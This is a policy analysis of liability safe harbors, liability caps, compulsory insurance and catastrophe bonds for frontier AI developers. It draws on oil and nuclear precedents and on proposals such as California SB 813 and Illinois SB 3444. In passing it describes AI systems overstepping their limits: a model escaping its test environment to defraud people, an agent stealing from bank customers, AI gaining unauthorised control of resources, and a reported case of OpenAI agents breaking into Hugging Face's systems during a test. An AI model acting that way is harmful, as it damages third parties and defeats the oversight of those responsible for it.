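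Higher liability may also have had harmful effects. The year after Congress passed the Act, the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* reported that tanker owners were looking for ways to shield themselves from liability, and that industry officials thought some of these methods could make spills more likely. The officials had an interest in lower liability, but there is some evidence of similar behavior in other industries. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), another study in Boomhower's review, argued that the number of small firms in dangerous American industries grew in the 1970s as courts became tougher on hidden workplace hazards such as carcinogens, which fits the earlier point that liability gives companies a reason to stay small.

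### From common accidents to rare disasters

The Texas and Superfund results show that firms can respond when liability puts more or less of their own money at stake. But the response may not be the same size for a nuclear accident or a deepwater blowout.

Texas's bond requirement worked partly because the state can easily see whether a producer has plugged its wells, so an insurer knows it will almost certainly have to pay if a client abandons one. At Texas's rate of $2 per foot, a well of average depth needed a bond of $6,600, about what the state estimated it would cost to plug. Boomhower puts the harm from an orphan well at roughly $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater. The bond was only about one-eighteenth of the harm, but it still worked because it was close to the cost of the precaution.

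Most precautions against disasters only reduce a small chance of harm, so a firm will pay for them only if it stands to lose far more than they cost. At the hypothetical plant described earlier, a $500 million liability cap left the firm no financial reason to spend even $1 million a year on precaution.

Firms and insurers also learn less about rare disasters than about common accidents. The Texas regulator's records list 533 blowouts between 1990 and early 2014, or about 22 a year, and thousands of rule violations. Insurers could use a producer's record to set its premium, and the producer could see what carelessness cost. Nuclear insurers have no such record of catastrophes. A company that has never had a disaster may mistake its luck for safety, and changing its liability will then have little effect on what it does.

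In Texas the bond rule mainly affected firms with less than about $1 million in yearly revenue, because larger ones could already pay for the damage they might do. Even a very large company could not fully pay for a $200 billion disaster, so compulsory cover might make large companies more careful too. But legislatures may require too little cover. *Managing Environmental Liability* reports that even for oil wells, where the costs are well known, the bonds required in 11 of 13 states were too small to pay for plugging an average orphan well.

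The form of the requirement may matter too. Trout cites research suggesting that requiring firms to hold more assets may work better when they mainly control the chance of an accident, while requiring insurance may work better when they mainly control its size. Texas allowed both, but 97% of bonded producers bought their bonds from insurers or banks, so the experiment provides little evidence about which works better.

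The finding that bad operators left is even harder to apply. Many insurers and banks sold bonds in Texas, so a producer that could not afford one was probably a poor risk. But if no insurer will cover a possible $200 billion loss at any price, a rule requiring that much coverage would force out careful companies along with careless ones.

Studies that count only disasters are unlikely to show whether liability caps affect safety. Suppose a country has 100 plants, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident, and a new cap doubles that chance. Over 20 years, the expected number of accidents rises from two to four. But there would still be a 24% chance of two or fewer, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the cap had done no harm.

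## Would safe harbors for frontier AI developers weaken their reasons for care?

Several recent American proposals would give a safe harbor to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer that met the stated conditions would be protected from certain lawsuits, so liability would give it no reason to take precautions beyond those conditions. Developers would probably become less careful if the conditions were easy to meet or nobody checked compliance, but demanding conditions could make some of them more careful, especially those that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

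### What the proposals would change

Ball (2025) acknowledges in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary tort law, which lets people sue for wrongful injuries, almost certainly already applies to AI developers for at least some harms. A careful developer isn't liable for negligence, so a safe harbor from negligence claims matters most to a developer that a court would otherwise find careless. But it also spares a careful developer the cost of a trial and the risk of being wrongly found careless.

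Much of the debate concerns misuse. If a customer uses a model to commit fraud or build a weapon, the victims may sue the developer because the customer has no money. Some safe harbor proposals cover only misuse, while others also cover harm an AI system causes on its own.

| Proposal | Who is protected | From which claims | On what conditions | Who bears the loss | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
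| Ball's plan | Certified developers | Tort claims over other people's misuse of a model | Yearly audits by a licensed private body; no recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Victims, unless the misuser can pay | Published in 2025 |
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Defendants whose AI model or application is certified | Personal injury and property damage | Certification at the time of the injury; no intentional misconduct | Victims | Replaced by later versions |
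| California SB 813, as signed | Nobody | None | Audits are voluntary and count as evidence | Unchanged from existing law | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| RISE Act | Developers whose products professionals use | Errors in work for a client | Published technical documents; no recklessness or willful misconduct | The professional or the client | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of frontier models | Certain disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Published safety protocol and report; no intentional or reckless conduct | Victims | Back in the Senate's Assignments Committee since May 22, 2026 |
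| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, but not developers | Losses from catastrophic risks of the models they assessed | A federal license; no willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | Victims, unless the developer is liable | House bill text of July 22, 2026 |

### Ball's certification plan

Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom and two other policy institutions, proposed that a government commission license private bodies to write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit it about once a year. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could revoke the protection if the developer failed to meet the standards.

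Ball would leave developers liable for what they do themselves. For example, victims could sue if a model escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding people. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply.

Developers would choose their own certifier, so certifiers could attract business by setting lax standards. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's license for negligence, every developer it certified loses its protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because an accident at one of its customers could expose the others to lawsuits too.

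The threat to revoke a certifying body's license works only if developers believe the commission would carry it out. The commission might hesitate if the body had certified most of the industry, since revocation would expose careful companies to liability along with the one that failed. Ball calls the measure blunt and intends it for serious misconduct.

The yearly audit is another weak point. Ball reports that developers update their models almost every week, so a company could pass an audit in January and release a much more dangerous model in June. The certifier would have to monitor the company between audits to notice the change.

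Ball also describes milder versions of the plan. A law could remove the protection for accidents above a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. It could also replace the protection with a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Either version would keep some liability for the worst accidents, where a complete safe harbor reduces a developer's potential losses the most.

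### How California dropped the protection

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that began with a similar design. Under the version of March 26, 2025, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state attorney general would have chosen the private certifiers. A company sued over an injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by showing that a certifier had approved the AI model or application involved.

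This safe harbor was much broader than Ball's. It covered a developer's own failures as well as its customers' misuse. Only intentional misconduct removed it, so a reckless certified developer would have kept its defense.

The committee's analysis warned that immunity discourages careful planning and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. It also found the controls on certifiers weak, because the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan and each applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations qualified to be certifiers, so it had an interest in the bill beyond its policy goals.

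The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's status after a certified model did significant harm. But the company's defense depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury, so a later revocation would apparently not have helped people already hurt.

Business groups and victims' lawyers, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, opposed the bill. The committee still approved it 10–0, but McNerney soon weakened the protection. The May 1 version gave certified developers only a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

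SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, gives developers no immunity. It has a state agency set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028, and lets developers decide whether to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

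A developer can therefore use an audit as evidence of its care and still be held liable if it neglected a precaution that the auditor missed. Liability still gives developers a reason to do more than the standard requires. But they gain less from an audit than they would under a safe harbor, so fewer may volunteer for one.

### Professionals who use AI

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from liability when its product makes a mistake while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documents about the model and tell professionals about its known limitations. A developer would lose the protection if it engaged in reckless or willful misconduct.

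The client could still sue the professional for careless use of the product. This is somewhat like nuclear law, which channels liability to the reactor operator, and it makes sense for mistakes that a professional can catch. A doctor can question an AI system's diagnosis but cannot inspect how the developer trained it, so the doctor's liability gives the developer little reason to fix hidden faults. The RISE Act is also less relevant to catastrophes than the other proposals, because professional mistakes usually harm one client at a time.

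### What Illinois SB 3444 would have covered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have protected developers only in very large disasters. It would have applied to anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or $100 million of computing. The protection covered "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, that a model caused or materially enabled.

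The harm also had to come either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a human hacker directed a model to shut down a power grid, ordinary liability would still have applied, even if the damage reached $2 billion.

SB 3444 would therefore have protected developers when their own systems acted autonomously, a kind of case in which Ball thinks victims should be able to sue. Developers have the most control over such systems, since no customer's actions come between the developer's choices and the harm.

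The protection had three conditions:

1. The developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

The protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harm, decided when a risk was too high, reduced risks, and protected unreleased models from theft. It also had to explain whether outside experts took part. The report had to summarize the test results and the developer's response to any risks it found. Developers could redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets.

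These conditions required disclosure but no particular level of safety. A developer could satisfy the testing requirement by describing a weak test and then carrying it out. A more ambitious protocol could even be a disadvantage, because each added promise would give victims another chance to show that the developer had broken its protocol and lost its protection. The text also required the developer to follow the protocol only before release, although many dangers become apparent once people start using a model.

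The bill offered easier ways to comply. A developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements for AI, or let a federal agency test its models, regardless of how well they did. A developer also did not need new documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated.

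The exception for reckless conduct would have left some liability in place. Recklessness roughly means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer that released a model after a test revealed one might have lost its protection, while a developer that never ran the test might have been only negligent and kept its protection. The oil spill cap has a broader exception, since the cap also lapses when a violation of a federal safety rule causes the spill.

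### A bar on claims, with no payment to victims

SB 3444 would have barred claims completely once the harm reached the threshold, so it was not a liability cap. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals money from bank customers, and a court would find the developer negligent but not reckless. The table shows what the developer would owe if it had met the bill's conditions and had enough money to pay.

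| Amount stolen | Ordinary negligence | Hypothetical $1 billion cap | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |

The developer would have owed less for a $5 billion theft than for a $900 million one. The bill would therefore have removed the financial reason to invest in equipment that keeps a billion-dollar accident from growing. Near the threshold, a developer could even have saved money if the damage grew. Deliberately letting that happen would presumably have counted as intentional or reckless conduct, but failing to prepare years earlier might not have.

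Ball's milder version reverses the threshold, giving full protection for smaller accidents and less or none for larger ones. That design is better for precaution because it restores liability for the accidents that do the most harm.

Unlike the nuclear law, the Illinois bill, SB 3444, also did not require insurance, and it created no compensation fund like the one for oil spills. Victims could have sued whoever built the weapon or ran the AI agent, but such people will rarely have enough money to pay for a disaster.

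### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026). It also hoped that state laws would lead to a national framework. According to PPC Land (2026), this support was a change for OpenAI, which had previously mostly defended itself against restrictive legislation.

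OpenAI's argument is plausible for the transparency requirements, which could help outsiders discover weak safety practices. But a legislature can require the same documents without taking away victims' claims. The safe harbor adds something only if it persuades developers to do what they otherwise would not, or to release useful models they would otherwise hold back. OpenAI's statements do not show that it would have withheld a model from Illinois without the protection.

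Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." It supported a competing bill, SB 3261, that would have required developers to publish safety plans, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

Two law professors criticized SB 3444 in the same article. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind does not usually matter under the law when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said that developers would receive almost complete protection in exchange for very little. Weil had worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, but the bill's text supports his description.

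The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate set four successive deadlines for the bill and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on the last one, May 22, 2026. It was still in committee in mid-July, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

Illinois enacted a different AI safety law, SB 315, that month. It does not give individuals a right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. This differs from a safe harbor, because a law can leave out a new right to sue without barring the negligence claims that people could already bring.

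### How the condition changes precaution

The earlier model of a hypothetical plant, where an accident would do $10 billion of damage, can show how a safe harbor affects a developer's decisions. Suppose courts apply a negligence rule and define reasonable care as spending $23.0 million a year.

A developer that can pay the full $10 billion meets that standard, but one with only $2 billion spends $6.9 million on precaution and expects to pay $10.0 million a year in damages, or $16.9 million in total.

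Now suppose the law offers both developers complete protection if they take the precautions on a certifier's list, and the certifier makes sure they do. Each will accept if following the list costs less than staying outside the safe harbor.

| Cost of the required precautions | Developer that can pay $10 billion | Developer with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | Spends $23.0 million; 0.10% chance of an accident | Spends $6.9 million; 0.50% chance |
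| $5 million a year | Accepts; 0.61% chance | Accepts; 0.61% chance |
| $16 million a year | Accepts; 0.20% chance | Accepts; 0.20% chance |
| $30 million a year | Declines; 0.10% chance | Declines; 0.50% chance |

A safe harbor with an easy condition makes both developers less careful. If the condition costs $16 million to meet, the richer developer becomes less careful and the poorer one more careful. The poorer developer spends more because the safe harbor saves it the damages it would otherwise expect to pay.

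The safe harbor benefits the people at risk from the poorer developer on average. Without it, they can expect $50 million of harm a year and $10 million of compensation. With it, they give up their claims to compensation, but the expected harm falls to about $20 million a year. If an accident did happen, though, its victims would lose the $2 billion they could otherwise have collected.

Even a very large company could not pay for a $200 billion disaster, so liability gives every developer too little reason to prevent one. A demanding safe harbor would replace this weak incentive with precautions that someone has checked. This is a better argument for a safe harbor than the claim that developers need relief from lawsuits. It does not support SB 3444, because a developer could meet the bill's conditions mainly by publishing documents.

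A voluntary safe harbor won't get developers to take precautions that cost them more than the protection is worth. In the example, if the required precautions cost $30 million, both developers decline the safe harbor and neither becomes more careful. A legislature that wants such precautions has to require them directly.

The certifier's checks are as important as the standard. If the list describes $16 million of precautions but developers can pass by spending $5 million, the results are the same as in the $5 million condition. A developer can also spend mainly on what the certifier measures and neglect everything else. Under ordinary liability, the developer would still have a reason to take an unlisted precaution, because a victim could argue that reasonable care required it.

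### Are courts any better at setting the standard?

Ball's main reply is that courts are poor at writing safety standards for AI. The judges and juries in the first cases would probably have no expertise in AI, and they would answer only the questions those cases happened to raise. Most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, so they give other developers little guidance. When cases reach a verdict, courts sometimes award very different sums for similar injuries.

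Ball adds that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. One of his examples is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and it caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if others were more to blame. He also worries that a single bad ruling could delay the American industry while it competes with China.

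Courts are especially slow to deal with rare catastrophes because they usually consider compensation only after someone has been hurt. A certifier can demand a precaution before the first disaster, although government safety rules can provide the same advantage.

Unpredictable courts also make a safe harbor more valuable to careful developers. Suppose courts in the example would wrongly hold the richer developer liable half the time even when it had taken reasonable care. Outside the safe harbor, it would then spend $23.0 million a year on precaution and expect to pay $5.0 million in damages, for a total of $28.0 million. It would therefore accept a safe harbor condition costing $27 million, which would reduce the chance of an accident from 0.10% to 0.07%. Ball's criticism of courts therefore supports a safe harbor only if the condition is demanding enough to secure this extra precaution.

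Ball's comparison with other technologies has a similar limit, because it supports exchanging liability for strict oversight and SB 3444 offered very little. He notes that a phone company does not have to compensate people whom its customers defraud by phone. He argues that making developers pay for every misuse of a general-purpose technology would make them responsible for far more than they control. But he also observes that many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

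Ball also criticizes the tort system because only about half of the compensation paid reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine injury program. But his own outline contains no compensation fund, so victims of misuse by a certified developer's customers would collect nothing from the developer.

The largest difficulty with a complete safe harbor is that any list of required precautions will leave some out, because, as Ball also acknowledges, researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. The developer may be the first to learn which precautions are missing, but a complete safe harbor removes its financial reason to take them until the certifier updates the list. California's approach handles this better, because courts can consider an expert audit without being bound by it.

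### What the FRONTIER Act does to tort claims

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require outside checks directly. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months. Each violation could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

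The bill neither bars nor caps tort claims against developers. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. These appear to include ordinary negligence law. A developer could presumably show a court a favorable assessment, but the bill does not make it a defense.

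Keeping negligence claims matters because the bill's safety standard is incomplete. Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed it. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and $5 billion in expected harm would seem to pass, even if spending another $10 million on precautions could prevent $1 billion of that harm. A negligence court could still find that reasonable care required the extra precautions.

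The bill does give a safe harbor to the verifiers. If a catastrophic risk that a licensed verifier had assessed led to a disaster, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, not for property loss alone. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than in most civil cases. A verifier that had met its obligations and followed the applicable federal rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

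Without this protection, few organizations might agree to assess models whose failure could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would then have little to fear from victims' lawsuits, so the threat of losing its license has to provide most of the incentive for care. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved did not meet the safety standard, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, provided the department is willing to revoke licenses when they don't.

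## Does frontier AI need a liability cap like the nuclear one?

Frontier AI developers have raised money and released models without a liability cap, so they do not have the problem that utilities described to Congress in the 1950s. Their business customers are closer to having it, because insurers are starting to exclude AI from ordinary policies, but capping developers' liability would not give those customers insurance. A cap is easiest to justify as part of a bargain in which developers accept strict liability and buy much more insurance than they have now.

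### A nuclear-style bargain

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes such a bargain and takes the Price-Anderson Act as his model. His rules would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute could define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of weapon or the target, such as a power grid. The argument has four premises:

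1. The developer should be strictly liable, because it can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. As models become more autonomous, the businesses that use them have less control over the risk.
2. The developer should be the only party liable. There would be less litigation, and insurers could commit more money to the developer's policy if the same accident did not also produce claims against many other companies they insure.
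3. The law should cap the developer's liability well above what the developer could pay. Bankruptcy already limits what victims collect, and without a cap premiums would be prohibitive.
4. The developer should have to buy insurance. Otherwise it would ignore losses beyond its means, and the companies that most underestimate the danger would tend to be the most successful.

The first premise is most convincing when an AI system causes harm on its own. But a bank that lets an AI agent make payments decides how much money the agent can move, and may be able to prevent a large theft more cheaply than the developer. If only the developer were liable, the bank would owe the victims nothing and would have less reason to set a sensible limit. Nuclear law gives parts suppliers similar protection, but they don't decide how the reactor runs.

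The third premise combines two different limits, the limit on an insurance policy and the cap on a developer's liability. An insurer that sells a $500 million policy already knows the most it can lose, even if the developer's liability is unlimited. Congress could therefore require developers to carry a stated amount of insurance without capping what victims can claim, as Germany does for reactors. A cap also protects the developer's own assets, so it lowers insurance costs only for a developer that would otherwise buy enough coverage to protect them.

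The richest developers may also be able to pay more than the cap. Trout wrote in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He no longer thought inability to pay was the main reason developers might take too little care. He doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for an accident. He put more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and competitors' ability to benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it. If these are the main problems, a cap would not solve them and would reduce what the richest developers owe.

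Private insurers could not cover a very high cap either. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of property and liability insurance, and he doesn't expect the market to offer much more than $500 million per developer for AI catastrophes. He would therefore require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each, with no exclusions for harm such as attacks on infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through an insurance company they own (a captive). If they did not form a mutual insurer, the government would threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

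### Would liability above $200 billion make developers more careful?

Trout argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would reduce activity without increasing care, but he gives no calculation for this figure. The earlier model of a hypothetical plant shows what his claim depends on. In that model, each additional $1 million of yearly precaution cuts the remaining chance of an accident by about a tenth. Suppose an AI accident would do $1 trillion of damage, and the developer could pay whatever the law required.

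| Most the developer can owe | Precaution ($ million a year) | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 30.0 | 0.05% | 500 |
| $200 billion | 53.0 | 0.005% | 50 |
| $1 trillion | 69.1 | 0.001% | 10 |

In this model, removing the $200 billion cap leads the developer to spend another $16.1 million a year on precautions, which is worth the cost because it prevents $40 million of expected harm.

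Trout's claim holds if useful precautions run out. If no precaution beyond the first $53.0 million would make an accident less likely, the developer takes the same care with or without the cap, but the cap saves it $40 million a year in expected damages. Its costs are $63.0 million a year with the cap and $103.0 million without it. A developer that expects to earn $80 million a year from a model would release it only under the cap, although the model costs society $103.0 million. The lower activity without a cap, which Trout presents as a drawback, would then be an improvement unless the public gains at least $23 million a year that the developer cannot charge for.

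Developers are probably not close to running out of precautions. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Developers can also test a model for longer, or release it to fewer people at first. Trout's 2025 article suggests that competition is probably making developers deploy AI faster and more widely than is best for society. If so, that is a reason to welcome some reduction in activity.

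### Developers have grown without a cap

In 1956, Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel into its reactor until someone solved the insurance problem. AI developers did not wait for a similar solution. OpenAI reportedly had no more than about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In September 2026, the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

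Revenue has grown quickly too. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, so the figure is uncertain. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at a similar level at the end of July. Anthropic has also agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, which is five times the insurance cover OpenAI reportedly had.

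This is better evidence than the companies' statements in the 1950s because it shows what developers and investors did. But it shows only that they accept the risk under current law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and no court has ordered a developer to pay for a catastrophe. Investors may think such an award unlikely, or expect the government to rescue a developer that faced one. Strict and unlimited liability could make them more cautious.

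Even so, insurance costs would probably not stop the largest developers. Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. At 10%, a $2 billion policy, if one were available, would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of OpenAI's reported revenue. Trout also notes that industry leaders say the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, could decide humanity's future. People who believe that are unlikely to leave the race because of insurance premiums.

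Smaller developers might not be able to afford that policy. Cohere, one of the startups in Trout's article, had about $100 million of annualized revenue in May 2025, half the policy's cost. A requirement to carry $2 billion of insurance could close such a company, much as proof-of-funds rules threatened small oil drillers. But Trout would apply the requirement only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

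### Customers face a different insurance problem

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. It reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for such exclusions, mostly using standard wording that became available in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader version that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could then lose its cover because someone alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

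Developers' contracts leave much of the risk with the same customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model whose mistakes lead to $30 million in claims from patients. Under such terms, the hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. If its own insurance excludes AI, the hospital bears the other $29.8 million.

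These contracts already cap developers' liability to their customers, but people who never signed one can still sue for the full harm. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no contractual cap limited what it could claim. By August, the company had asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed.

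A statutory cap for catastrophes would not help the hospital, because its $30 million loss is far too small to reach the cap. The cap could make customers worse off after a disaster, since victims who could collect no more from the developer might sue the businesses that had used its model. Congress could protect customers from those claims without a cap by making developers the only liable party.

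The shortage of insurance for customers may also be temporary. The insurer AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so. Specialist insurers already cover some AI risks, but only up to limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears that AI would be uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market is likely to develop.

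CSIS accepts that this could happen but worries about the delay, since cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It recommends a shared database of AI incidents so that insurers can estimate losses, and a deadline for them to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Both measures address the customers' problem more directly than a cap would.

### A federal backstop

For catastrophes, CSIS recommends layers of cover that resemble the Price-Anderson system. Private cover would pay first, then a pool funded by the industry after an accident, and then the federal government. A July 2026 report by an AI insurer, with co-authors from other insurers, AI developers and research organizations, suggested about $500 million for the first layer and a pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, the layers would divide a $200 billion loss as follows:

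| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cover | The developer or its insurers | $0.5 billion | 0.25% |
| Industry pool | AI developers | $20 billion | 10% |
| Federal backstop | Taxpayers | $179.5 billion | 89.75% |

This would commit more federal money than current nuclear law does. CSIS describes the government as backing the nuclear industry's pool, but for large reactors Congress has promised only to review any loss that exceeds the pool. A firm federal promise would protect victims of an AI accident better, but it would leave taxpayers with nearly all of a very large loss.

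CSIS argues that the federal backstop would cost nothing if the optimists about AI insurance were right, because it would never pay out. But like the nuclear cap, the backstop would have value even without a disaster. If a $200 billion accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the backstop would be worth about $18 million a year on average. If developers got it for free, they would have less reason to prevent the largest losses.

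The government could charge for the federal layer instead. Trout has proposed that it insure the risks that private insurers will not cover, at a premium based on each developer's risk. Like the yearly tax that Viscusi and Zeckhauser designed for oil drillers, the premium would reward care only if the government could tell which developers were careful.

Congress would also have to decide in advance which events count. CSIS recommends that the law define the type of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion dispute with its insurers over whether they could refuse to pay for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack by treating it as an act of war. The parties settled more than six years after the attack. Fathom funded the CSIS paper, which also recommends the licensed verifiers that Fathom developed.

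### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money that insurers will not. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes bonds like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold the money investors paid for the bonds. The developer would pay investors a yearly return, and they would get their money back at the end if no defined disaster happened. If one did, some or all of that money would go toward the losses instead.

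The commentary assumes that disasters would cost investors an average of 2% of their money each year. To attract investors to such an uncertain risk, the developer would pay five to seven times that, or 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The commentary suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

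Even $5 billion of bonds would pay only 2.5% of a $200 billion loss. The bonds are still useful because they separate the investor's risk from the developer's liability. Investors can't lose more than they paid for the bonds, so they don't need a statutory cap, and victims can still claim against the developer for any harm the bonds don't cover.

Developers would pay less if they scored better on an index based on independent safety assessments. A developer paying $10 million a year would save $5 million if it became safe enough to halve its payment. According to the commentary, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so the discount would probably have little effect at first. It would also reward only improvements that the index measured.

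Choosing the event that triggers payment is also difficult. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources without permission, could allow much faster payment but might miss a real disaster. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a measurable failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

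AI bonds would also be riskier for investors than hurricane bonds in one respect. A hurricane has little effect on most of an investor's other holdings, but an AI disaster would probably reduce the price of AI stocks at the same time. Investors might demand a higher return for that, or refuse to buy. The commentary argues that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that the risk of an AI disaster was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

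### Designs without a cap

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized the Illinois safe harbor bill, proposes punitive damages for accidents that are small enough to compensate but reveal that the developer was also risking a much larger loss. He proposes this because a lawsuit cannot make a developer pay for the worst disasters. The developer might have too little money, or there might be no courts left to hear the case.

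Suppose a careless testing practice has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $5 million for the smaller accident. To make the developer bear the full risk, a court would have to add $10 billion of punitive damages after the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 10% chance of happening.

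This would give a developer reason to fear the catastrophe even if it could not pay $10 trillion. But a court would have to estimate the chance and cost of something that has never occurred, and experts might disagree by a factor of a thousand. The method also depends on warning accidents, because a developer whose dangerous practice causes no harm until the catastrophe would pay nothing beforehand. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule.

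A nuclear-style cap would block most of the award in this example if it also covered punitive damages. Weil wants developers to carry insurance, but Trout reports that he would prefer it to pay only after the developer's own assets are gone, so that the developer still has money at risk.

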